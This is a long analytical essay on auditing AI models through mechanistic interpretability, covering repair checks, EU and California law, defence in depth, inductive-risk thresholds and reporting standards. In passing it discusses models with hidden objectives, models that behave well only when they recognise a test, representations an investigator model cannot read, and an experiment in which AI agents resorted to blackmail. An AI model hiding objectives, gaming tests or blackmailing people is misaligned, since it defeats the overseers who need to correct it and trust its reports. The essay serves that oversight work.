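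Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. This is a sensible test of usefulness, and it would penalise an explanation that only made people trust the model more. It is a weaker test of completeness, because a doctor can object to the model's reliance on a factor such as age only if the explanation mentions it.

If the doctor asks for a correction, the claim becomes broader, because the repair must also work for future patients. In Barez's design, an investigator model reads the main model's activations and answers questions about them. To remove the influence of hair colour, the system adjusts the main model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour affects the decision. The system then queries the investigator again to confirm the repair.

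That last check is circular, since training the model to produce a "no" may teach it to represent hair colour in a form that the investigator can't read. Barez also proposes checks that are more independent:

- testing the corrected behaviour on varied patients
- looking for damage to other abilities
- checking whether the old influence has returned through a substitute, such as date of birth in place of age
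- trying to restore the behaviour with adversarial prompts or a small amount of retraining

A failed repair can show what the original explanation lacked. If the behaviour continues, the researchers may have missed a component. If another ability deteriorates, they may have misunderstood what the component does. A successful repair is good evidence that the repair works, but weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. Barez argues that if a repair fixes the problem, the researchers must have found the right location, but Hase and colleagues successfully edited facts at layers where tracing gave no sign that the model stored them.

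Barez also expects that if the components needed for a behaviour are gone, no prompt can bring it back. This is true only if the repair removed every set of components that could produce the behaviour, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small show why that is hard to achieve. An auditor who certifies a repair is therefore claiming that one behaviour is absent, and should state the range of inputs the claim covers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests using mechanistic methods to check whether an attempt to remove a dangerous capability has worked.

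### What the law requires

The main legal requirements for explanation come from the EU's AI Act, and they require much less than a complete mechanistic explanation. Annex IV of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists what providers must document about a high-risk system. Point 2(b) covers the system's design, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help organisations that use the system interpret its output.

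A provider could probably satisfy much of point 2(b) by describing how it designed and trained the system. "General logic" could include a circuit but does not require one, and neither point specifies how much of the system's behaviour an explanation has to cover. Seth and Sankarapu make a similar complaint about Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. The Act sets no standard of accuracy for this, so a saliency map might satisfy a permissive reader without matching what the model computes.

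Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the organisation that used the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation can be partial, because it has to cover only the main elements of the decision. The system's role might simply be to produce a score that an employee was free to overrule, and explaining that requires no access to the model's internals.

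The documentation duty is one of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI models, relies on disclosure and incident reports and does not require developers to explain how a model works. SB-1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required safety determinations by third parties. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB-53 kept the earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them.

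They argue more broadly that laws like these presuppose absence claims that nobody can yet verify. They measure an *audit gap*, the difference between the access implied by the evidence a law accepts and the access independent auditors usually get. In their assessment, current tools and access cannot close the gap for SB-53, though they acknowledge that coding the gap involves judgement. They also acknowledge that a company can comply through documents and its own attestations, so it can obey the law even if regulators cannot check what they would need to know.

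### Eight requirements for a mechanistic audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets a higher standard than these laws do. Its eight requirements cover four kinds of work:

- Experts in the field where the system will operate define the safety properties.
- Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them.
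- Someone translates the explanation into terms those experts can use, with an estimate of its coverage.
- Auditors verify that any corrections last and check them for side effects.

Barez's agenda divides much the same work into eight research questions, from forming a hypothesis about the model to testing whether a correction persists.

According to the ICML paper, current methods fail two of the requirements because they cannot locate circuits automatically at scale and cannot translate explanations faithfully into an expert's concepts while measuring how much the translation covers. The first failure affects every audit question, though a presence claim needs only one successful search. Mahale finds that defensible choices of method lead to different circuits, which suggests that faster automation would not be enough by itself.

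The second failure matters most when an expert has to act on the explanation. Suppose a circuit accounts for 90% of a medical model's behaviour and someone summarises it for a doctor in three sentences. The summary may cover much less than 90%, and the doctor can't tell from the circuit's score how much less. A coverage estimate for the summary would help her decide how far to rely on it. But a coverage figure below 100% can't by itself show that the model lacks a hidden mechanism, because the mechanism could be in the unexplained part.

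### Several layers of evidence

Few audits depend on interpretability alone. Barez and colleagues recommend using it as part of *defence in depth*, in which several imperfect safeguards compensate for each other's failures. On this view, an incomplete explanation can still be useful, because behavioural tests, monitoring and other checks may catch what it misses.

How well this works depends on whether the methods miss different things. Suppose an auditor has three methods, each of which misses 28% of hidden mechanisms. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same mechanism is

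0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28 = about 2%

Now suppose that 10% of mechanisms are invisible to all three methods, and that each method independently misses 20% of the others. Each still misses 28% overall, but the chance that all three miss is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = about 11%

Adding more methods of the same type would never bring this below 10%.

The second case seems closer to the available evidence. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the related problem that many of the card's evaluators came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues only that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently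 than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

Interpretability is valuable as a layer of an audit largely because it can fail differently from behavioural tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, every method that observes its behaviour in tests will give misleading results, but a method that reads its activations may not. Interpretability adds less if it only detects what prompting would have revealed. An auditor choosing a method to add should therefore care more about how often it finds what the other methods miss than about its overall success rate.

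Some safeguards do not depend on finding the mechanism. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which operational controls substantially reduced how often AI agents used blackmail, although the underlying tendency remained. An auditor who cannot show that an agent has no harmful objective may still be able to show that it cannot send an email without a person's approval. This is also an absence claim, so it requires a complete list of the ways the agent could send email. That list is far easier to complete than a list of everything the model might be trying to do, because engineers built the email channels and can inspect them.

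## How do values decide which explanations count in an audit?

Some chance of error remains however many methods an auditor combines, and she has to decide whether it is small enough. She can use evidence about the model to help estimate how likely she is to be wrong, but not to determine how much being wrong would matter.

The philosopher Helen Longino's distinction between constitutive and contextual values helps to describe this decision. *Constitutive values* are internal to science. *Values in Science*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives accuracy, consistency, simplicity and testability as examples. *Contextual values* are moral, social, political and practical. An auditor applies a constitutive value when she rejects a circuit because it fails on half the test sentences, and a contextual value when she asks for twice as many test sentences because the model will set drug doses for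 patients.

According to the *value-free ideal*, scientists should keep contextual values out of their reasoning as far as they can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a standard version that covers both gathering evidence and accepting theories. The ideal has always allowed values some role in science. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, notes that people widely accept a role for them in choosing research projects, limiting experiments on human subjects and applying technology. The dispute is about the stages in between, when scientists describe their data and decide what to conclude.

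### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known objection to the ideal is the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, credits it to Carl Hempel and Richard Rudner. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never completely proves, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

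Rudner thought this argument much stronger than the familiar point that values influence which problems scientists study. A defender of the ideal can answer the familiar point by saying that scientists choose a problem before the science begins. That reply does not work for accepting a hypothesis, which Rudner took to be part of any scientific method.

A short calculation makes the argument precise. Suppose that wrongly accepting an explanation costs A, wrongly rejecting it costs R, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the explanation is wrong, then

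expected cost of accepting = p × A

expected cost of rejecting = (1 − p) × R

Accepting is cheaper when p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, which means when

p < R ÷ (A + R)

In the earlier example, an auditor searched for a hidden objective in a model and found none, which left about a 5% chance that it had one. Whether she should accept the claim that it has none depends on where the model will be used.

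| Use of the model | A | R | Highest acceptable chance of error | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a chemical plant | 99 | 1 | 1% | Reject |
| Recommending films | 4 | 1 | 20% | Accept |

The same evidence passes one audit and fails the other, although both auditors could agree about every fact concerning the model.

The standard depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors, so serious consequences do not always call for a stricter one. If the model diagnoses a fatal disease, wrongly keeping it out of hospitals might kill as many people as wrongly letting it in. If A and R are both 99, the threshold is 50%. Douglas points out that institutions already set their standards this way. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

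The rule has an odd consequence for claims that something is present in a model. Suppose releasing a model with a hidden objective would do 99 units of harm and holding back a harmless one would do 1. Wrongly accepting the claim that the model has a hidden objective then does 1 unit of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 99, so the auditor should accept the claim whenever the chance of error is below 99%. She would accept it even if she thought it only 2% likely to be true. A 2% chance may be a good reason to hold the model back, but it is a very poor reason to believe the claim or state it in a report, so "accept" in this calculation can only mean "act on".

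### Explanations for a purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to mechanistic interpretability, where they consider the value-free ideal unattainable and probably undesirable. Many researchers in the field hope to make AI safer or easier to govern, and these aims influence how much evidence they demand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see the field as closer to climate science or public health than to theoretical physics, but they still expect researchers to share reproducible, quantitative results that others can assess.

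They also argue that the best explanation depends on its intended use. Someone who wants to intervene crudely on a model may need much less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance. They quote a saying they call "Dmitry's Koan", after Dmitry Vaintrob, that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that precision needs a metric, and that choosing one is another value judgement. For example, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

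Values enter this argument in two ways. A person's purpose determines which explanation they need, and the stakes determine how much evidence they need before relying on it. Only the second conflicts with the value-free ideal, because its defenders already accept that values determine which question is asked.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a standard that does not depend on anyone's purpose. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the model's activations. For a given metric, how well they match is a matter of fact, but people use their values to decide how close is close enough.

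### Six decisions that depend on values

Anyone who writes a standard for explanations has to make at least six decisions that depend on contextual values. Suppose an auditor examines a model that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, like COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions.

An auditor of a model that scores people's risk of reoffending has to choose which behaviour to explain. If her main concern is public safety, she will ask why the model gives low scores to some people who go on to reoffend. If she is more concerned about people being kept in prison unnecessarily, she will ask why it gives high scores to some people who don't reoffend. The two errors may have different mechanisms, so a good explanation of one could be useless for the other.

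The contrast she chooses determines what is relevant, and her choice can express a concern for fairness. If she asks why a man received a high score rather than a low one, his four previous convictions may be most of the answer. If she asks why he scored higher than a man with the same record who lives elsewhere, the relevant factor is his postcode. Sullivan observes that people from groups known to suffer bias may ask "why this decision?" to find out whether bias played a part. An explanation that leaves out the postcode could fail to tell them, even if it would satisfy someone else.

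The auditor also decides which inputs to sample. Suppose an explanation reproduces 95% of the model's behaviour for men but only 50% for women, and women make up a tenth of the cases. Then

coverage of the usual mix of cases = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

coverage with women and men weighted equally = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

If the standard requires 90%, the explanation passes only with the usual mix of men and women. An auditor who weights the two groups equally may think that women are entitled to as good an explanation as men, even if there are few women.

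Ignoring small effects keeps explanations manageable, but how small an effect must be to ignore depends on whom it harms. Suppose a model scores prisoners out of 100, adding one point for those from certain postcodes, and parole boards refuse anyone above a fixed score. An auditor who ignores effects below two points will accept an explanation that doesn't mention postcodes. But if the extra point applies to 100,000 prisoners whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 1,000 of them would be refused parole because of it. An auditor who considers that a serious injustice needs a lower threshold, so that the explanation has to include postcodes.

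The coverage an audit requires depends on how people will use the explanation, as does the amount of disagreement between analysts that a regulator will tolerate. For the parole model, 80% coverage might be enough to choose which files a person should reread, but far too little to certify that the model ignores race. The threshold calculation does not give the required coverage, because R ÷ (A + R) limits the chance that a claim is wrong, not the share of behaviour left unexplained.

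Finally, someone has to understand the result. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that researchers who are debugging a model need an explanation that is faithful to it, while a user deciding whether to trust one prediction usually needs an explanation that is easier to grasp. They describe a proposal by Anders Søgaard to choose the explanation with the lowest weighted total of its discrepancy from the model and its size. In a simple version,

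total = discrepancy + w × size

where w is the weight given to brevity. Suppose a detailed explanation has a discrepancy of 2 and a size of 30, and a short one has a discrepancy of 10 and a size of 3.

| Audience | w | Detailed explanation | Short explanation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with a month to study it | 0.1 | 5 | 10.3 | Detailed |
| A parole board with an hour | 1 | 32 | 13 | Short |

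Nothing inside the model determines w.

The audience can also affect what type of explanation is acceptable. Sullivan compares COMPAS with an imaginary cancer-risk model that also uses postcodes. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she needs more screening because her area was once polluted and people there have more cancer. But a judge who refuses parole because people from the prisoner's area often reoffend has not given him an acceptable reason, since he can object that what matters is what *he* would do. Both explanations could describe the models equally accurately. Sullivan concludes that fairness and justice require the prisoner's explanation to connect the statistics to something relevant about him.

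An explanation that people find clear can still mislead them. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, discuss an experiment in which people who used interpretable models became overconfident in obviously wrong predictions. They advise caution about such studies because the participants are typically not experts and have no experience with the model. An auditor who chooses a short explanation for a parole board should still check that it helps the members notice errors.

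### When only the stakes change

Most of these decisions change the question the auditor asks. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that contextual values matter even when the question stays the same. In her view, when the stakes are higher, researchers need more independent evidence that the patterns a model relies on hold in the world, and stronger evidence that they have correctly identified those patterns. An audit of the model's workings mainly concerns the second kind of evidence.

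Sullivan compares a model that recognises skin cancer in photographs with one that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Researchers trained the two in much the same way. But wrongly accepting that a face reveals sexual orientation could do great harm, because gay people face discrimination in much of the world, and earlier theories that faces reveal people's nature helped to justify racism and eugenics. She therefore demands more detailed evidence about how the face model works. Saliency maps suggested that it relied heavily on features such as makeup and hairstyle, although the researchers had been trying to study the structure of the face.

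This comparison does not isolate the effect of the stakes. Doctors already had good evidence that melanomas look different from healthy moles, whereas the proposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation was scientifically controversial. We should want more evidence for the controversial claim even if a mistake would harm nobody.

In a better example from Sullivan, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that those at low risk could recover at home. A simpler model trained on the same data learned that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death, which was true only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not put it into use. A moderate chance of such an error might be tolerable if the network were used only to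 suggest ideas for further research, but it is intolerable if the network is used to decide which asthma patients to send home.

Sullivan also suggests that the stakes affect whether someone understands. She imagines Zoe, who urgently needs an apartment and worries that a housing website filters listings by race or nationality, and Thijs, who is in no hurry and doesn't suspect filtering. Both read on the website that their listings were chosen for "users like you". On Sullivan's account, Zoe has to know more than Thijs to understand why she sees her listings. It seems more natural to say that they understand equally well but Zoe needs to understand better. Auditors can demand more evidence when the stakes are higher without changing what "understand" means.

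### Can auditors just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be, scientists should leave that decision to other people. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A single decision to accept or reject it would therefore be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences of a mistake.

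His proposal removes the odd result about presence claims. An auditor who thinks there is a 2% chance of a hidden objective can report 2%, and a regulator can hold the model back without anyone having to accept that the objective exists. The proposal also suits audits because several organisations with different thresholds may rely on the same report.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has already decided that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, along with the fact that textbooks list the laws of electrodynamics without attaching a probability to them. He conceded that these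 difficulties might be fatal to his view, but denied that they could save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey seems right about belief, since a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a statement about her confidence. But an auditor has to write a number down, and to reach it she has to accept many other claims.

Douglas illustrates this with a study completed in 1978, in which researchers gave rats different doses of the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Classifying a doubtful slide as cancerous risks exaggerating the danger of dioxin, while classifying it as healthy risks understating it. Researchers make these classifications before they calculate any probabilities. They could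 try to report their uncertainty about each classification, but Douglas points out that they often lack a good estimate of such errors, and that they must also judge whether any estimate is reliable enough to accept.

Auditors of neural networks face similar choices. To estimate how often a method finds hidden objectives, they have to decide what counts as finding one and whether objectives planted by researchers resemble those that arise naturally. Suppose an auditor can say only that her method finds between 20% and 80% of hidden objectives. If she again starts from a 10% chance that the model has one and finds nothing, the remaining chance is between about 2% and about 8%.

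A regulator with a 1% threshold should reject the claim that the objective is absent, and one with a 20% threshold should accept it, whichever figure the auditor prefers. If the threshold is 5%, the result depends on which figure she chooses. She can avoid choosing by reporting the whole range, but then the regulator has to choose, probably with less expertise.

Douglas similarly points out that policymakers usually need scientists to interpret data for them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Jeffrey's proposal is still good advice when an auditor can follow it, because it leaves the largest value judgement to the people who will act on the report, but it can't remove the smaller judgements that went into the number.

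### Do facts about the model settle the answer?

Someone who accepts all this might still object, as Craver does about explanation in general, that values only affect which question we ask. Once an audit has specified the behaviour, the contrast, the inputs and the rest, the model's workings determine which explanations meet the standard. For example, whether a postcode adds a point to a prisoner's score doesn't depend on whether anyone considers this unjust.

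Grote and Buchholz defend a similar position about choosing between accurate and interpretable models. They argue that if people specify the domain and purpose well, they can sometimes decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability on purely epistemic grounds, meaning grounds that concern only truth and knowledge. Many philosophers hold instead that only moral or social values can settle this. Sometimes one model is both accurate and interpretable. They cite Cynthia Rudin's finding that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. In other cases one aim clearly comes first, as when biologists use AlphaFold to predict protein structures. Grote and Buchholz think accuracy matters more there for now, since nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold.

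They are right that not every choice in machine learning needs a moral judgement. If a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, a court loses no accuracy by using the simple one. But their argument depends heavily on the condition that someone has specified the model's purpose, and people with different values will dispute the purpose of a parole model.

Williams and colleagues give values a larger role. They say no way of dividing a network into parts is value-neutral, and they would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For an audit, this conflicts less with the objection than it may seem to. A goal can make one set of parts more useful than another, but an intervention based on either set will be reliable only if the causal account that uses that set is correct.

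The objection is right that values can't make an explanation true, though they help decide which explanations are good enough for an audit. But inductive risk remains, because the facts about a model don't determine when someone knows enough about it. After making all six decisions, the auditor still has only a limited set of tests, which may have missed a route from postcode to score. She has to decide whether the remaining chance of error is acceptable, and that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

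### Wishful thinking and an interest in passing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists value commitments and personal interests among the influences that an objective result should be free from. If the argument from inductive risk is sound, some influence of values is legitimate, and auditors need to distinguish it from the influence that an audit has to exclude.

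Douglas argues that values can help us decide how much evidence to require but are not evidence themselves. In the threshold calculation, values should therefore affect the losses, A and R, but not the probability, p. An auditor who lowers her estimate of the risk from 8% to 4% because she hopes the model is safe has made a mistake, however good her motives, and so has one who raises it because she distrusts the company.

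A developer's interest in passing an audit can affect the verdict even if it doesn't distort the estimated chance of error. Suppose that releasing a model with a hidden objective would cause losses of 4 to its developer, from fines and lost customers, and 95 to everyone else. Wrongly holding the model back would cause a loss of 1, all of it to the developer. If the developer counts only its own losses, it should reject the explanation when the chance of error is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. If it counts everyone's, the threshold is 1 ÷ (99 + 1), or 1%. At a 5% chance of error, the developer could accept the explanation without believing anything false, and the public would still have good reason to reject it. The developer's losses belong in the calculation, but a company that bears so little of the harm should not decide how much the harm counts.

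The same interest can influence the other decisions. A developer that knows its explanation works badly for women could choose to sample the usual mix of cases. An impartial auditor might have chosen that sample too, so no one can infer the motive from the choice alone. The dioxin study raised the same difficulty. An industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides made dioxin look less dangerous, and people then used it to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. But many of the slides were doubtful, and someone could have reached a lower count by honestly requiring clearer signs of cancer.

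An inconsistent standard is better evidence of bias. Suppose a developer ignores effects below two points when testing whether postcodes influence parole, but cites a one-point effect as proof that its safeguards work. The developer is favouring itself, whatever the right minimum effect size is.

Developers may also choose explanations because they reassure people. Sullivan describes how Amazon tells customers why it recommends a product, for example because other people bought the same two items. A company can test which wording makes customers trust it more or buy more, and the most effective wording need not be faithful to how the recommendation model works. A developer could choose an explanation for a regulator in the same way. A parole board's limited time can justify a shorter explanation, but not one that misdescribes the model, because the board would then misjudge the risk it was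 accepting.

Schuster and Boge propose checking whether different methods of explanation give the same result in comparable contexts, a test that does not depend on anyone's motives. Each method should first give consistent results when researchers vary how they apply it in relevant ways, since several unreliable methods can agree on a wrong answer. If a developer had several conflicting explanations and submitted only the most reassuring, an auditor who ran the other methods would discover the conflict.

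## How can an audit state its standard of explanation openly?

Unless a developer writes down its standard of explanation, nobody can tell whether it changed the standard to suit the result. Researchers' proposals for stating a standard openly include documenting the assumptions behind an experiment or the conditions under which auditors worked, collecting criticism of published explanations, and grading the qualities of those explanations.

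### Stating causal assumptions

*Position* warns that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities and interventions in different papers, which makes results hard to compare. Another 2026 paper asks researchers to disclose their *identification assumptions*, which must hold for an experiment to establish a causal claim. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, it lists three:

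- The circuit includes every route by which the model does the task.
- Intervening on one route does not activate another.
- The difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour.

The backup heads show why the second needs stating, because removing the name movers measures the damage and the compensation together.

Under this proposal, a paper's abstract would say whether the claim is causal and what strategy supports it. A separate section would list the assumptions and give a test for each one, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a finding that would count against it.

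As evidence that researchers neglect this, the proposal reports a review of ten papers, later extended to 30 with two coders. None of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved, reported a score such as faithfulness instead.

The zero is less damning than it sounds, because for the larger sample the coders read only abstracts and basic information about each paper, and an abstract rarely shows what sections a paper has. A paper can also state its assumptions without giving them a section. The coders also agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 on whether papers stated their assumptions. When a further check compared new codes for the 30 papers with the earlier ones, kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance. The paper also unfairly faults Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern about parallel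 pathways. Other researchers raised that concern in 2024, after Wang and colleagues had published their work, and Wang and colleagues had reported the backup heads themselves.

The proposal is still good, because the assumptions can be false even when the score is high. For example, the earlier toy model needs P and either A or B. The circuit of P and A is both necessary and sufficient, but the first assumption is false.

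The forum post *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* would extend disclosure to the choice of variables. It argues that reproducing how researchers labelled the parts of a model will matter more than reproducing their code. For GPT-2 small, that would mean recording how someone decided to call an attention head a "name mover".

### Reviewing explanations in public

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a website where researchers can post criticism, replications, negative results and unfinished work at any time. Experts would turn the points that hold up into guidelines, which professional auditors could consult along with the arguments behind them. Other software would trace each claim to the experiments, plots and assumptions that support it.

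One of their examples concerns the indirect-object circuit. In a comment on LessWrong, a researcher retested the circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, which may have an innocent explanation. But an auditor who had read only the original paper, with its 87% score, would not know that a retest had raised this question.

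Tracing would show what else is in doubt when one piece of evidence fails. Lan and colleagues imagine a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Researchers identify the responsible components by their effect on the probability of the label "urgent". Auditors reproduce the results, then measure the components' effect on the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent". Several components that had looked important now have little effect, or the opposite effect, and the auditors reject the study for clinical use. With tracing, anyone who had relied on the study's claim would get a warning.

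Lan and colleagues also built a simple checklist tool for claims about minimal circuits. It gives a written explanation to a language model and asks whether the text satisfies ten guidelines:

1. It claims a minimal or sparse circuit.
2. It gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient.
3. It gives evidence that the circuit is necessary.
4. The circuit is small.
5. The result holds on new or different data.
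6. The examples are not cherry-picked.
7. Interventions support the causal claim.
8. The researchers compared the result with a null baseline, such as a random model.
9. They repeated the analysis from different random starting points.
10. They explored ties when removing parts.

A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit satisfied the first eight items on the checklist and failed the last two. The tenth item matters because a researcher who breaks a tie both ways may discover that two parts are alternatives. The checklist has no item for circuit completeness, so breaking ties both ways is its best protection against a missing backup.

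A developer could pass by describing tests it ran badly or never ran, because the tool reads only the explanation. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be one consideration among many.

### Recording how the audit was done

Even a perfect description of an experiment leaves out facts that affect how far to trust it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard record of an audit's context. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

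Auditors' time and access matter especially when they claim that something is absent. "We found no hidden objective" is weak evidence that none exists if the auditors had two days and could inspect only the features the developer chose to share.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025. For each topic, a report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what they evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest. Twelve reports discussed their assumptions, but none did so comprehensively. No report specified what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

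Official rules did little to correct this. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, eight required or recommended disclosure about integrity, and two about access and resources. Reporting may have improved since then.

These scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report would receive full marks for review if it admitted that nobody had reviewed it and justified this. That is a sensible way to grade openness, but a regulator would be wrong to treat a high score as approval. Readers also can't easily verify what a card says, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge.

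### Grading several virtues

Someone with two well-documented explanations still has to choose between them. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to offer an *Explanatory Virtues Framework*, a list of properties they consider signs of a true explanation. An explanation has *accuracy* if it makes the observed data probable, and *fruitfulness* if it also makes probable data that nobody had when it was devised. It has *unification* if it accounts for many observations together, and it is *nomological* if it appeals to general laws.

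Another virtue is being *hard to vary*, which guards against rescuing a bad explanation with convenient exceptions. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Suppose an explanation gives the data a probability of 1/8 and takes 10 bits to write down. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability minus the length in bits, which is −3 − 10 = −13. Adding an exception raises the probability to 1/2 but takes 4 more bits, so the score falls to −1 − 14 = −15 and the exception isn't worth adding. If the exception took only 1 bit, the score would rise to −1 − 11 = −12, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

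The list does not include completeness as a separate item. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss Wang and colleagues' test of circuit completeness as one way to encourage simplicity. This is odd because adding backup heads to pass the test makes a circuit larger.

They do show that including everything is not enough. A record of every calculation a network performs on an input represents the network completely, and it does well on accuracy and precision. But it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and doesn't help predict anything new, so they call it a valid explanation but not a good one. This is consistent with Craver and Kaplan's norm, which requires an explanation to include *only* the relevant factors and would exclude most of the record.

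Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to grade methods as well as explanations. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy but poorly on unification and general laws, because researchers tend to study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs satisfy many of the virtues. The grades have three levels and are the pair's own judgements, so another assessor might grade differently.

An auditor who uses the framework must decide how much weight to give each virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest, but allow researchers to make different trade-offs for different uses. Simplicity deserves less weight when an auditor is looking for every route to a dangerous behaviour, since the simplest account may omit a backup route.

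| Proposal | What it makes visible | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stated causal assumptions | What must be true for the experiment to support the claim | Whether the assumptions are plausible enough |
| Public review, from Lan and colleagues | Criticism, failed replications and the evidence for each claim | Which guidelines to adopt and whose expertise counts |
| Audit cards, from Staufer and colleagues | Who did the audit, with what access and incentives | Whether those conditions were good enough |
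| Explanatory virtues, from Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Which good qualities an explanation has or lacks | How much each quality matters |

An audit could use all four proposals, since they complement each other. It could also report the error bars that *The Dead Salmons* recommends and the disagreement between analysts that Mahale's rule would allow. But none of these proposals requires an auditor to state which losses justify the threshold for accepting an explanation, so an audit has to add that.

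### A specimen statement

Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a guide to reporting results, recommends writing "a circuit faithful to" a behaviour under a named procedure, instead of "the circuit for" it, because other procedures may find other circuits. It also separates the claim that a head belongs to a circuit from any claim about the head's role.

Suppose engineers want to know which parts of GPT-2 small to study when it confuses two names. Using Wang and colleagues' results, an auditor could write:

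| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | A circuit of 26 attention heads reproduces most of the behaviour under the test below. The audit makes no claim about each head's role. |
| Phenomenon | GPT-2 small gives the indirect object's name a higher logit than the subject's name. |
| Contrast | Why "Mary" rather than "John", and not why "Mary" rather than any other word. |
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The claim does not extend to other text. |
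| Ablation | The test replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The MLPs keep running. |
| Coverage threshold | The circuit's average logit difference must be 80–120% of the model's. |
| Result | 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%. The circuit passes. |
| Known gaps | Removing some sets of heads from both leaves the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. The circuit also matches many individual sentences poorly. |
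| Intended use | Choosing which heads to study first. Nobody should use this result to certify that a repair has removed the behaviour. |
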